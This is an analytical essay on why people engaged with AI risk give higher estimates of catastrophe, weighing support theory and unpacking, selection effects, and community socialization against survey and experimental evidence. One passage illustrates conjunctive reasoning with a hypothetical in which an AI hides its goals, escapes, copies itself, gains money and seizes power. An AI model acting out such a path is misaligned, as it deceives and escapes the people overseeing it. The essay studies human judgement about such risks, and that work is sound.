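Detail can raise an estimate in another way. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that a person has in mind for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the formula for the judged probability that A is true and B is not, when exactly one of them must be:

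P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. The theory also includes an assumption about "unpacking" a description, which means listing its parts. If A consists of two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, then in general

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

People tend to give a higher probability to "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to "death from natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing. If they judge each cause separately, their estimates tend to add up to an even higher total.

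Experts make this mistake too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes that together covered every possibility. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These add up to 164% instead of 100%. Each average was higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so the physicians overestimated whichever outcome they were asked about.

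For AI, suppose that catastrophe has 1 unit of support in a newcomer's mind and all other outcomes together have 19. The newcomer's estimate is 1/20, or 5%. The newcomer then reads about specific kinds of catastrophe, such as loss of control, new diseases designed with AI, and wars between automated armies. Support for catastrophe rises to 2 and the estimate to 2/21, or 9.5%, although the newcomer may have vaguely included these possibilities in the first estimate. The numbers are invented, but the rise is about as large as the gap between the 5% and 9% medians among AI researchers.

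Extra information can have the same effect even if it doesn't favour any particular answer. Koehler and colleagues told Stanford undergraduates that a student called Greg was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and had taken a course on logic. Different people judged different majors, and the average probabilities added up to 148%. The undergraduates then learned that Greg had also taken a course on comparative government, had worked with disabled children and at an investment bank, and was interested in class differences. These details point to different majors, but the total rose to 188%.

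News about AI can often make both a very good and a very bad future easier to believe in. For example, a more capable system may be better at medical research and also harder to control. People who follow the subject hear more of this news, so they may give a higher estimate when asked only about catastrophe.

Naming the alternatives reduces the problem. When the question about Greg listed the other three majors, the total rose only from 134% to 153%. Similarly, in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, engaged researchers gave a higher median than others on the extinction questions, which name only the bad outcome, but the same median on the question that also lists good outcomes. We'd expect this if engaged researchers have a more detailed picture of catastrophe. But the questions are about different outcomes, and round numbers could have produced the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence.

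### Remembering dangers and remembering safeguards

Defenders of the learning explanation can reply that the higher estimate may be the better one. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 doctors at Stanford. About half of the doctors gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", while the others had three more diagnoses on their list. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities.

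Appendicitis was one of the diagnoses missing from the short list, though it is an obvious possibility for pain in that place. A doctor who had forgotten about it, and gave it a reasonable probability after seeing it on the longer list, would be making a better judgement without learning anything new about the patient. Redelmeier and colleagues call this a memory effect. They treat the heart attack result as an attention effect, because the four outcomes were only different lengths of survival and the physicians could not have forgotten one of them.

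If studying AI risk mostly reminds people of dangers they had overlooked, their higher estimates are a kind of learning, but if it mostly draws their attention to dangers they had already taken into account, the rise is a mistake. We can't tell from the surveys which is more common.

Eva and Brooks (1999), in *Generating Support*, offer another reason to think that unpacking is partly rational. They argue that a list of examples makes a category seem large, and it makes sense to give a large category a higher probability. A newcomer who sees a long list of ways that AI could go wrong may reasonably conclude that there are many. But this justifies a higher estimate only if the length of the list is a good guide to the size of the risk, and someone with enough time can write a long list of ways for almost anything to go wrong.

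People can also unpack the safe outcomes. The doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31%, but those with the long list gave it 16%, because their list named more of the alternatives. Similarly, someone studying AI risk could learn about different ways for things to go well. AI might remain a tool, developers might find and fix dangerous faults, governments might slow development, or progress might stall. If this doubled the newcomer's support for a safe future from 19 units to 38, the estimate of catastrophe would fall from 2/21 to 2/40, the original 5%.

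This should work because the bias comes from describing one side in more detail than the other, not simply from asking about one side. Redelmeier and colleagues showed this by giving the heart attack case to 149 medical students. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the probability that the patient would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

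Hirt and Markman found that participants who explained two different outcomes made less biased judgements than those who explained one, even when the two weren't opposites, because considering one alternative led them to think of others. But the alternative had to seem plausible. So if a newcomer has just read a strong case for worry, a weak case for reassurance may not correct the bias.

A study by Edward Wisniewski and others found that unpacking a category into unrepresentative examples made people judge it less probable, contrary to support theory. This gives some support to the learning explanation, because it suggests how a caricature could keep a newcomer's estimate too low. Someone whose only example of an AI catastrophe is an army of killer robots may think a catastrophe less likely than someone who has heard no examples.

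Another reply is that studying a catastrophe in detail can also lower people's estimates, if they divide it into steps that must all happen. A detailed story can't be more likely than any one of its parts, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge it to be. A story in which an AI hides its goals, escapes, copies itself, gains money and seizes power might seem 40% likely to someone who has just read it. If the same person then gave each of the five steps a 70% chance, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be only 17%.

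Multiplying the probabilities of steps can mislead people too. Anyone can make an event look improbable, even one that has already happened, by dividing one path to it into enough steps, and the result leaves out every other path. The newcomer's 2% after hearing about instrumental convergence covers only one kind of catastrophe, so it is only part of a full estimate. Two people could therefore read the same books and move in opposite directions, if one listed more ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and the other listed more steps in each. The AI Impacts surveys recorded how much researchers said they had thought about the subject, but not whether they had spent that time considering more paths or more steps.

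## The case that worried people choose the subject

The AI Impacts surveys also didn't ask why some researchers had thought about the subject more than others. The selection explanation is that many who had thought about it more did so because they were already worried, a possibility Grace and colleagues raise. If this is the whole explanation, studying AI risk needn't have changed anyone's estimate.

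Selection can happen at the start, if worried people are more likely to take up the subject. It can also happen later, if people who find the first arguments weak are more likely to stop reading.

### Who takes up the subject

Suppose 800 people out of 1,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, the other 200 put it at 20%, and nobody ever changes their estimate. One in twenty of the people at 2% goes on to study AI risk, compared with two in five of the people at 20%.

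| | People at 2% | People at 20% | Total | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study AI risk | 40 | 80 | 120 | 14% |
| Don't study it | 760 | 120 | 880 | 4.5% |
| Everyone | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 5.6% |

In a survey of these people, those who had studied AI risk would give an average estimate about three times as high as everyone else's. The medians would be even further apart, at 20% and 2%. Someone who saw only the survey might conclude that studying AI risk raises a person's estimate by nearly ten percentage points, though in this example it has no effect.

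In this example, worried people are eight times as likely as the others to study the subject. The link between study and worry is much weaker among AI researchers, so much less selection could produce it. About 47% of the researchers who answered an extinction question in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 researchers count as engaged, and half of them give such an answer, compared with 45% of the other 600. Selection alone could produce this gap if 43% of the researchers with higher estimates became engaged, compared with 38% of those with lower estimates. People would only have to be slightly more inclined to read about things that worry them, so it would be surprising if selection played no part.

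Another of the survey's results fits this explanation. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 11% said "almost entirely" and another 44% said "to a large extent". A researcher who thinks this has little reason to read about those concerns. But the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than other researchers.

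The audience at the Harvard event is a more direct example, because they were already very worried when they arrived. But some may have studied the subject before, and people who go to a public event may differ from people who take a long-term interest in AI risk.

Worry about AI doesn't always lead people to study its risks. Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI could follow an instruction to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. People also choose a subject because of a job offer, a good teacher or a friend, and some avoid subjects that frighten them.

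Selection also doesn't explain where the worry came from. If the 200 people at 20% got that estimate from a film or a gloomy temperament, learning had little to do with it. If they read one good article, raised their estimate and then took up the subject, both explanations are partly right, and a survey that measures only how much people have thought about the subject can't separate them.

### Who gives it up

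Selection can create a gap even if everyone starts with the same estimate. Suppose that 1,000 people all start at 5% and read the same introductory article. Half find it convincing and go up to 8%, while the other half find it weak and go down to 2%, so the average is still 5%. Then 60% of the convinced readers carry on with the subject, but only 10% of the unconvinced ones do. Before anyone reads a second article, the 350 people who carry on have an average estimate of about 7.1%, and the 650 who stop have an average of about 3.8%.

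The effect gets stronger if the case is long. Suppose it takes up three books, half the readers of each book find it convincing, and only those readers go on to the next. Of 1,000 people who read the first book, 250 will read the third, and all 250 will have found the first two convincing. The 500 who rejected the first book will have read only a third of the case. Its supporters can then truthfully say that most of its critics have never engaged with most of the arguments. They could say this whether the arguments were good or bad, as long as the first book was plausible enough to keep some of its readers.

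Nuño Sempere (2023), a forecaster who is uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk, recommends Philip Trammell's blog post on selection effects of this kind, *But have they engaged with the arguments?* If people who dislike the first arguments rarely read the rest, the answer for critics will often be no, even when they are right. The question is still fair, because some critics haven't understood what they are rejecting.

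Sempere also quotes a discussion among members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group. One member argued that people who first hear the case for AI risk and think the chance can't be more than one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as dissidents in the field. The forecaster was especially concerned about losing people with relevant knowledge, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger neural networks will develop the necessary abilities, and engineers who find AI progress slow. AI has advanced quickly since then, which counts against both doubts, but people with better objections may have left for the same reason.

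This kind of selection can also produce sincere stories of conversion. In the example with one article, 300 of the 350 people who carried on had raised their estimate after reading it, and they could honestly say an argument changed their mind. Another 450 lowered their estimate and stopped, so anyone who interviews people working on AI risk will never meet them. When several safety researchers say they were sceptical until they read the arguments, this is therefore weaker evidence for the learning explanation than it seems.

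Nobody knows how many people leave in this way. The AI Impacts surveys may count some of them as engaged, because the question is about how much thought people have given the subject in the past. A researcher who spent a year on AI risk, decided it was nonsense and went back to computer vision could still tick "a lot", and their low estimate would bring down the engaged group's figures. Someone who gave up after one article would probably count as less engaged, so the gap in the surveys is more likely to come from people who leave early than from people who leave after long study. Worried people may also leave, because the subject is distressing or they see nothing useful to do, and some critics stay to argue.

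### Which arguments get made

People who leave a subject early also tend not to write down their objections, or at least not to spend years improving them. Sempere thinks this has made the published case for AI risk look stronger than it is. A small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time finding convincing arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments against. This is harder to fix than newcomers hearing only one side, because even a careful newcomer who looks for the other side's best arguments won't find them if nobody has worked them out.

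One of the Samotsvety forecasters compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics, the reasoned defence of Christian belief. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of apologetics, so the apologists have a prepared answer to every common objection, while their opponents often haven't heard the best apologetic arguments. The forecaster guessed that most apologists, libertarians and Marxists have "a genuine sense of dialectical superiority" for this reason, but pointed out that the better-prepared side can still be right. Defenders of evolution, for example, have also built up many replies to creationists.

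A bad argument can survive for a long time if it is hard to understand. One participant in the discussion took some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence, and more time to see why they fail. Someone who gives up on a difficult argument after an hour won't be able to explain its flaws, even if it has some.

Sempere also writes that some enthusiasts report that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case for AI risk, and that they can convince each one by talking through that objection. This could mislead people. Suppose ten newcomers have ten different objections, each good enough to reduce the odds of catastrophe by a fifth. One objection would lower an estimate of 10% to about 8%, and all ten together would lower it to about 1% if the objections are independent. But each newcomer brings only one objection to a conversation with a defender who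 has years of material, so the newcomer will probably leave more worried. Sempere would prefer to collect all the evidence on both sides and weigh it together.

In one reply under the post, a commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, argued that people may have put more total effort into looking for arguments against the risk, but that the effort was shallower. Someone writing a newspaper column finds different arguments from someone working on the problem full-time. This concedes much of Sempere's point, because Sempere thinks the sceptical side lacks years of full-time work.

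The commenter also argued that Sempere's comparison with apologists was unfair. Many people who worry about AI belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or to the rationalist community, which tries to improve people's reasoning. The commenter thought both groups were much more inclined than apologists to look for flaws in their own arguments. That may be true, but it is an insider's judgement, and apologists might make the same claim about themselves.

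A better reply was that an imbalance of effort matters less as a debate gets older. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as into finding reasons to relax, the imbalance matters less by the thousandth argument than by the tenth, because both sides have probably found the most important arguments by then. Readers can then judge the arguments for themselves without worrying that everyone has missed something huge. This is less reassuring because the subject has changed. Sempere points out that many early arguments were about imagined systems that don't much resemble the deep learning systems companies later built. Each time the technology changes, people have to work out again which old arguments apply, and the side with more full-time workers will get more of that work done.

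Sempere answered that the commenter worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the opposite. The commenter pointed to their own published list of reasons to be less worried. They also argued that machine-learning researchers, who far outnumber people working on AI risk, have money and status at stake in presenting AI as safe. But even a large group with a motive to argue against the risk may produce few careful arguments if most of its members ignore the subject.

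The commenter also warned Sempere that a sceptic could accuse worried people of filtering the evidence if they published more reasons for worry than for hope, but could doubt that they were really so worried if they published equal numbers of each. Sempere replied that the problem could arise without dishonesty, just as the large number of medieval proofs of God can be explained without a conspiracy. In Sempere's view, experimental results, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still be persuasive, but weak or fuzzy arguments would count for much less.

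Sempere's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe was around 10%, close to the 9% median among engaged AI researchers. In the post, Sempere mainly attacked estimates of 70% or more. Selection among arguments may therefore better explain why a few people are nearly certain of disaster than why engaged researchers give slightly higher estimates than their colleagues.

### Philosophers of religion

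Philosophy has a much larger gap of the same kind. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 72.8% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism. Among the 47 specialists in philosophy of religion, 72.3% were theists, compared with 11.6% of the others. A researcher has asked philosophers of religion how they came to their subject and whether they changed their minds.

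Although 47 is a small group, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists two surveys with more specialists and similar results. In one, 73% of 271 philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 24% of other philosophers. In the other, 61% of 119 specialists were theists, compared with 15% of the rest. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* reports that 67% of philosophers overall accepted or leaned towards atheism in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

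On the learning explanation, the arguments for God are good and specialists know them best. On the selection explanation, religious people are more likely to take up the philosophy of religion. Pearce's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* quotes Adriano Mannino, who called these explanations "expert knowledge" and "selection bias". Mannino proposed testing them by looking at why specialists entered the field and how their beliefs changed afterwards.

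De Cruz analysed survey answers from 139 philosophers of religion, 61% of them theists, recruited through a mailing list and two blogs. Asked what had led them to specialise, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, their religious identity or experience, or both. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and 20% their education. Only 7% said they wanted to spread or defend a religious view. De Cruz summarises the main religious motive as "faith seeking understanding", and some atheists had a similar motive. One had lost her faith during an introductory philosophy course and had been trying ever since to understand what had happened.

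Seventeen respondents had moved from religious belief to nonbelief or agnosticism, and 13 had moved the other way. Without these changes, the proportion of theists would have been about 64% instead of 61%, so conversions to theism can't explain why specialists are so much more religious than other philosophers.

Mannino concluded that selection was the better explanation, because more specialists had moved away from theism than towards it. Mannino's percentages differ slightly from those in De Cruz's paper, but they probably come from an earlier analysis of the same survey, so they don't count as separate evidence.

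But Mannino's comparison is flawed because far more specialists started out as believers, so more people could lose their faith than find it. De Cruz reports that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics used to be religious, and that 11 of the 85 current theists used to be atheists or agnostics. That means 86 of the 118 specialists started as believers and 32 as nonbelievers.

| Starting point | People | Changed sides | Share |
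| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believers | 86 | 12 | 14% |
| Nonbelievers | 32 | 11 | 34% |

So the nonbelievers were more than twice as likely to change sides. This calculation leaves out 21 people with other or unspecified beliefs, and the numbers are small, but it is more favorable to the learning explanation than Mannino's version.

It still doesn't show that the arguments for God persuade most people who study them, because everyone in the survey had become a philosopher of religion. An atheist who is persuaded by an argument for God has a new reason to specialise in the subject, while one who finds the arguments poor may switch to another field. A student who loses their faith may also lose interest in religion. De Cruz notes that those who stopped believing often did so as undergraduates, before they would have specialised. The survey also doesn't cover the earlier beliefs of other philosophers.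 If many of them were raised religious too, part of the gap may exist because they lost their faith while the future specialists kept theirs.

Even so, religious motives and nearly balanced conversions make selection the most likely explanation for much of the gap. The case also shows how large a gap selection can produce among people whose job is to assess arguments.

De Cruz doesn't think that selection alone gives a philosopher a compelling reason to change their views. The fact that a Christian's upbringing led them into the field doesn't show that they reason badly about it. De Cruz is more concerned that specialists have neglected whole areas of the subject. Most of them have a Christian or secular Western background, and they have written little about polytheism, Taoism or Mormon theology. This gives them a reason to be less confident, because they have never considered many of the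 alternatives. Sempere similarly worries that the most important missing arguments about AI risk may be ones that nobody in the field was inclined to develop.

The comparison with AI risk is limited because many people acquire a religion from their parents long before they hear any philosophical argument about it, but few people grow up with a view on AI catastrophe. Someone who was worried about AI before studying it is more likely to have been persuaded by an argument or by watching the technology improve, and so may already have learned something relevant.

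### Selection among the unworried

People with low estimates may be a selected group too. A professional forecaster who comes to believe that AI could well cause human extinction may leave general forecasting to work on AI safety. The forecasters who remain would then be less worried on average, even if none of them had found a flaw in the arguments. This could have lowered superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, which was 0.38%.

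The loss of worried forecasters probably didn't lower the median much. If the 10 most worried people in a group of 100 forecasters leave, the new median falls between the answers that used to be 45th and 46th from the bottom, instead of 50th and 51st. A large share of the worried forecasters would probably have to leave to bring a median down from the AI experts' 3% to 0.38%, unless opinions near the middle were very spread out.

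Selection could matter more among people who build AI. Someone whose salary and reputation depend on advancing the technology has a reason to avoid books about how it could kill everyone. Those who read them anyway and become very worried may quit. In that case, the low estimates of less engaged researchers would partly reflect avoidance and would not be an unbiased baseline.

Critics of AI safety make the opposite accusation, that safety researchers have jobs and status only as long as the risk seems high. Defenders reply that there are much easier ways to get rich and famous. Such motives may well influence people, but they are too easy to find on either side. The same accusation would fit anyone who studies nuclear war or climate change, so it can't show which estimates are too high or too low.

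MIRI's history fits poorly with a simple version of the selection explanation. According to the commenter who replied to Sempere, MIRI originally aimed to bring about advanced AI as quickly as possible, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became worried only during its first few years. If this account is right, Yudkowsky came to the subject because he believed advanced AI would be enormously important, not because he was worried about it.

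Other people may choose the subject because they expect AI to matter a great deal, for good or ill, and some of them may start out more hopeful than afraid. This would fit the engaged researchers' slightly higher median estimates for both an extremely good outcome and extinction or disempowerment.

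## The case that a community shapes its members' estimates

Few people study AI risk alone. They join reading groups, take courses, post on forums and find jobs alongside others who think about the same problem. According to the socialization explanation, contact with these people raises their estimates. Newcomers can't check most of the arguments about machines that nobody has built yet, so it is sensible for them to consider what thoughtful people around them believe. But many of those people did the same when they arrived. A group could therefore hold a high estimate for years even if few of its members, however honest and intelligent, had worked it out for themselves.

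Suppose a newcomer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% joins a group that averages 20%, and each year moves a quarter of the way towards the group's average. The newcomer's estimate will be 8% after one year, 11% after two and about 13% after three, without any new evidence about AI. An estimate that starts at 60% will fall to 50% after one year and 42.5% after two. So if this explanation is right, members' estimates should converge over time, and the most worried newcomers should lower theirs. The explanation doesn't account for the group's original average of 20%, which must have another cause, such as its founders' arguments or temperaments.

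### How people join

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) open *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* with an imagined computer science student, whose story they say is close to a real and common path. The student is interested in the ethics of AI and joins a campus group whose members read books like *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The student also finds web forums where people debate what AI will do to humanity. These discussions persuade the student to choose a career in reducing the risks. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

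Such groups still recruit on campus. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, where students talked about their careers. An interested student can take an AI safety course from BlueDot Impact. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists a "very active", invitation-only Slack group for the course's participants and facilitators, where they can stay in touch after the course ends. The student may then join a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. By then, the student's teachers, friends, referees and likely employers may all know one another.

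Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying this network in 2022. They started with the FTX Future Fund, which gave money to many projects on AI risk before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. They interviewed people and analysed four kinds of activity: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They also argue that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. A prize competition could help with both, by paying newcomers to work on a question the community already considers important and giving the winners a reputation within it.

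*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of practice for the field, draws a stronger conclusion from the study. It points to the close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warns of a monoculture.

The study is good evidence that a community exists through which estimates could spread. But it doesn't measure anyone's estimate before and after joining, so it can't show that they do spread. Most academic fields also have their own jargon, standard books and famous names, and the study doesn't examine other communities in enough depth to show whether AI safety is more closed than they are. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, she called many of its fears speculative, but said that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest and that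 not all of them were effective altruists.

### How company could change an estimate

The most respectable way a community shapes its members' estimates is through trust. Someone whose colleague has spent ten years on a problem has a good reason to move towards the colleague's estimate. This becomes a problem when people lose track of who is trusting whom. If one researcher studies the evidence and arrives at 30%, and nine others adopt the figure out of respect, an outsider who hears ten people say 30% has heard only one independent judgement.

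Some people who introduce others to the subject worry about this. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes people who are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". It also mentions a possible defence, that people may be able to do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That may be true, but their estimates would then be very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

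If trust has a large effect, estimates should cluster by workplace or mentor. The 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk hints at this, since respondents from MIRI gave much higher estimates than the rest. But only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, and people with high estimates may be more likely to apply there. People who rely on trust should also give a different number when they try to ignore their colleagues' opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) came close to testing this by asking 17 experts for their own view of the future, with as little deference to others as possible. A full test would also collect their estimates after they take other people's opinions into account, and compare the two.

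Ahmed told Overthink that two of the main things people look for in these communities are being taken seriously and having somewhere to discuss the subject without stigma. Once they have found such a place, they may not want to risk their standing by calling the danger tiny. Sempere suspects that this happens in the San Francisco Bay Area, where community leaders may treat belief in a high risk as a sign of rationality. Sempere has noticed that people who move there often become more worried, though this is only an impression. They also meet many of the best-informed researchers there, so the learning explanation would predict the same thing.

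If this motive is strong, people's answers should depend on who is listening. One commenter on the 2021 survey had noticed that, when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting, they unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities that AI would transform the world within ten years. Another commenter had collected about 15 earlier estimates of the risk and was surprised that the survey's results were higher than most of them. Definitions of the risk varied, but some people who are worried about AI may also tone down their estimates when they speak publicly under their own names. So the wish for respect could raise the numbers people give to friends and lower the ones they publish.

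A community also affects which arguments its members hear. Ahmed describes a small canon for newcomers that includes *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, all by philosophers who worked at Oxford. Critics have also written a great deal, especially AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as biased hiring software. But a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. Members of the safety community may therefore miss good objections. If so, they should be able to list many more arguments for worry than against it, and similar students should give different estimates after taking courses with different reading lists.

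A community's influence could be stronger when members are separated from their usual surroundings. Sempere, who took part in a rationality camp for young people, came to think that taking people out of their normal lives made them more receptive to strange ideas, whether right or wrong. One of the camp's instructors said the camp had been trying to reduce this problem since separating from its parent organisation after 2019.

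A career can have a similar effect, even on someone who doesn't care about money. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. After so much effort, it would be painful to conclude that the problem was minor. If careers affect estimates, a person's estimate should rise after they take a job in the field and fall after they leave it, even if the evidence about AI stays the same. Testing this would require surveying the same people before, during and after the job, and the results would still be hard to interpret because some people leave when they stop believing in the danger.

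### What the Effective Altruism Survey found

Most of the figures on how views change in such a community come from the Effective Altruism Survey, now run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Respondents say how much priority effective altruists should give to causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, but they aren't asked to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

People can give AI a higher priority without thinking a catastrophe is more likely. Someone who has always put the chance at 3% may come to care more about future generations, or discover useful work to do. In the 2022 survey, people who thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration in doing good tended to give AI a higher priority. So some of the changes in these surveys are probably changes in values.

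The most useful analysis follows the same people over time. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time?*, matched 184 people who answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a "top" or "near top" priority, and only 7 lowered it from that level. By contrast, 9 people raised global poverty and 17 lowered it. The shift towards AI was less one-sided at the top of the scale, where 24 people newly rated AI their top cause and 13 no longer did.

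Individual people did change their answers, and a split of 36 to 7 is too lopsided to be chance. But the other 141 people stayed on the same side of the line, and anyone who had left the movement by 2017 was unlikely to answer the second survey. Events outside the movement may also have changed people's views. In 2016, for example, a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, which many experts had expected to take much longer. Without a comparison group outside the movement, we can't tell how much of the shift came from the community and how much from the news.

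Hurford and Barnett also found that in 2017, about half of the people who had discovered effective altruism by 2013 gave AI a top or near-top priority, and that the share was lower among those who had discovered it later. They suggest that exposure to the movement makes people more inclined to support work on AI safety. But newcomers were less keen than veterans on global poverty as a cause in 2015 and keener in 2017, so people who join in different years may simply have different views from the start.

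Many members say their priorities have changed. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* (2019), 42% of 1,944 respondents said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved. When respondents had to choose one broad cause, 55% of those who chose the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk, had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Most of the people focused on the long-term future therefore probably did not arrive with that priority. However, a switch from nuclear war to AI would also count as a change, and people can misremember what they used to think.

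More recent surveys suggest that involvement matters more than time since joining. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss) reports that highly engaged respondents in 2022 rated AI risk highest on average. In this group, 47% gave their highest rating only to causes associated with the long-term future, compared with 26% of less engaged respondents. But when Elsey and Moss controlled for engagement and several other characteristics, people who had joined recently rated most causes higher than people who had joined earlier. *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss) asked how the movement should divide its resources. Highly engaged respondents gave an average of 38.9% to long-term causes and less engaged ones gave 29.7%, while the year a person joined made no substantial difference.

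So being around for years doesn't seem to be enough on its own. This is compatible with the socialization explanation, because someone can read a newsletter for ten years without making a friend in the movement, while a newcomer can share a house with AI safety researchers within a month. But people who like the movement's focus on AI may also get more involved, while those who dislike it drift away. The survey's measure of engagement may add to the link. A commenter on the 2022 results argued that the measure mainly reflects work within the movement, so someone with a career in global health could count as less engaged despite being just as committed.

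Which groups people belong to seems to matter too. After accounting for other characteristics, Rethink Priorities found that members of LessWrong, a rationalist forum with a lot of discussion of AI risk, were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future as their top cause. For people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends work on AI risk, the difference was 15 points. These gaps are large, but people who already care about AI have more reason to join that forum or ask for that coaching. The full model explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices. Respondents who reported no engagement also favoured the long-term future more than those with mild or moderate engagement, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more contact always has more influence.

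In the 2024 survey, people who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. This seems to count against trust as an explanation, but someone can distrust mainstream experts and still rely heavily on the movement's own experts. The 2022 survey is more encouraging, because highly engaged people were more likely to say that they had learned a lot from effective altruists with different priorities.

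### Disagreement inside and pressure outside

Members of the community disagree more than they would if it simply told them what to believe. Estimates in the 2021 survey were far apart, and the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also held a variety of views, although they were asked not to defer to others, which would have brought out their differences. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that critics accused the field of ideological homogeneity because of its ties to effective altruism and related movements, and that the field has since taken in more perspectives, including research on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

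This makes a strong version of the socialization explanation hard to believe, but a weaker version remains possible. A community could make very low estimates unfashionable while its members still argued over whether the answer is 10% or 90%. Weak social influence would also be enough to explain the small gap among AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. But most of the engaged researchers in those surveys don't work on AI risk, and many may have little contact with the community that Ahmed studied.

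Even if people got their estimates from their friends, the estimates could be right. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer because a teacher or doctor told them, and very few have read the research. Their belief is reliable because it goes back to people who checked, and because other researchers would have noticed a serious mistake. Estimates of AI risk may also go back to people who checked, since some members of the community have studied the arguments in great detail. But a serious mistake would be harder to notice, because there are no past human extinctions to compare an estimate with. Ahmed also complained to Overthink that leading figures in the field never have to discuss publicly what society would lose if they were wrong.

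Socialization may also partly explain the lower estimates of less engaged researchers. A doctoral student in an ordinary machine-learning department who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may worry about looking foolish, and may settle on a lower number or avoid the question. The student may also have few worried colleagues to talk to. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers concerned about existential risk from AI have built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If socialization affects both more and less engaged researchers, we can't tell from the gap between their estimates which group has the more distorted view.

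The norms at AI companies don't always make people less worried. Qureshi introduces an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has attended the AI industry's parties and conferences and interviewed its workers off the record. Many of the industry's researchers expect AI to replace huge numbers of jobs, and some think it could kill everyone, but they continue to build it. Company culture may influence their beliefs about the danger less than their sense of what it is normal to do about it.

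## Where the readings differ, and what changes over time show

A single survey can't distinguish between learning, selection and socialization, because any of them would produce higher estimates among people who have studied AI risk than among people who haven't. The three explanations lead to different predictions about people who didn't choose to study it, people who study it with different peers, and people whom researchers follow for years.

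| Case | Learning | Selection | Socialization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People assigned to study the subject | Estimates rise | Estimates stay about the same | Estimates rise if teachers or classmates are worried |
| People who study it alone or among sceptics | Estimates rise about as much as anyone else's | Estimates stay the same, though people who chose the subject start high | Estimates barely move for people on their own, and fall among sceptics |
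| People who leave the subject | They keep the higher estimates they acquired | Their estimates were already low when they left | Their estimates drift towards those of their new colleagues |
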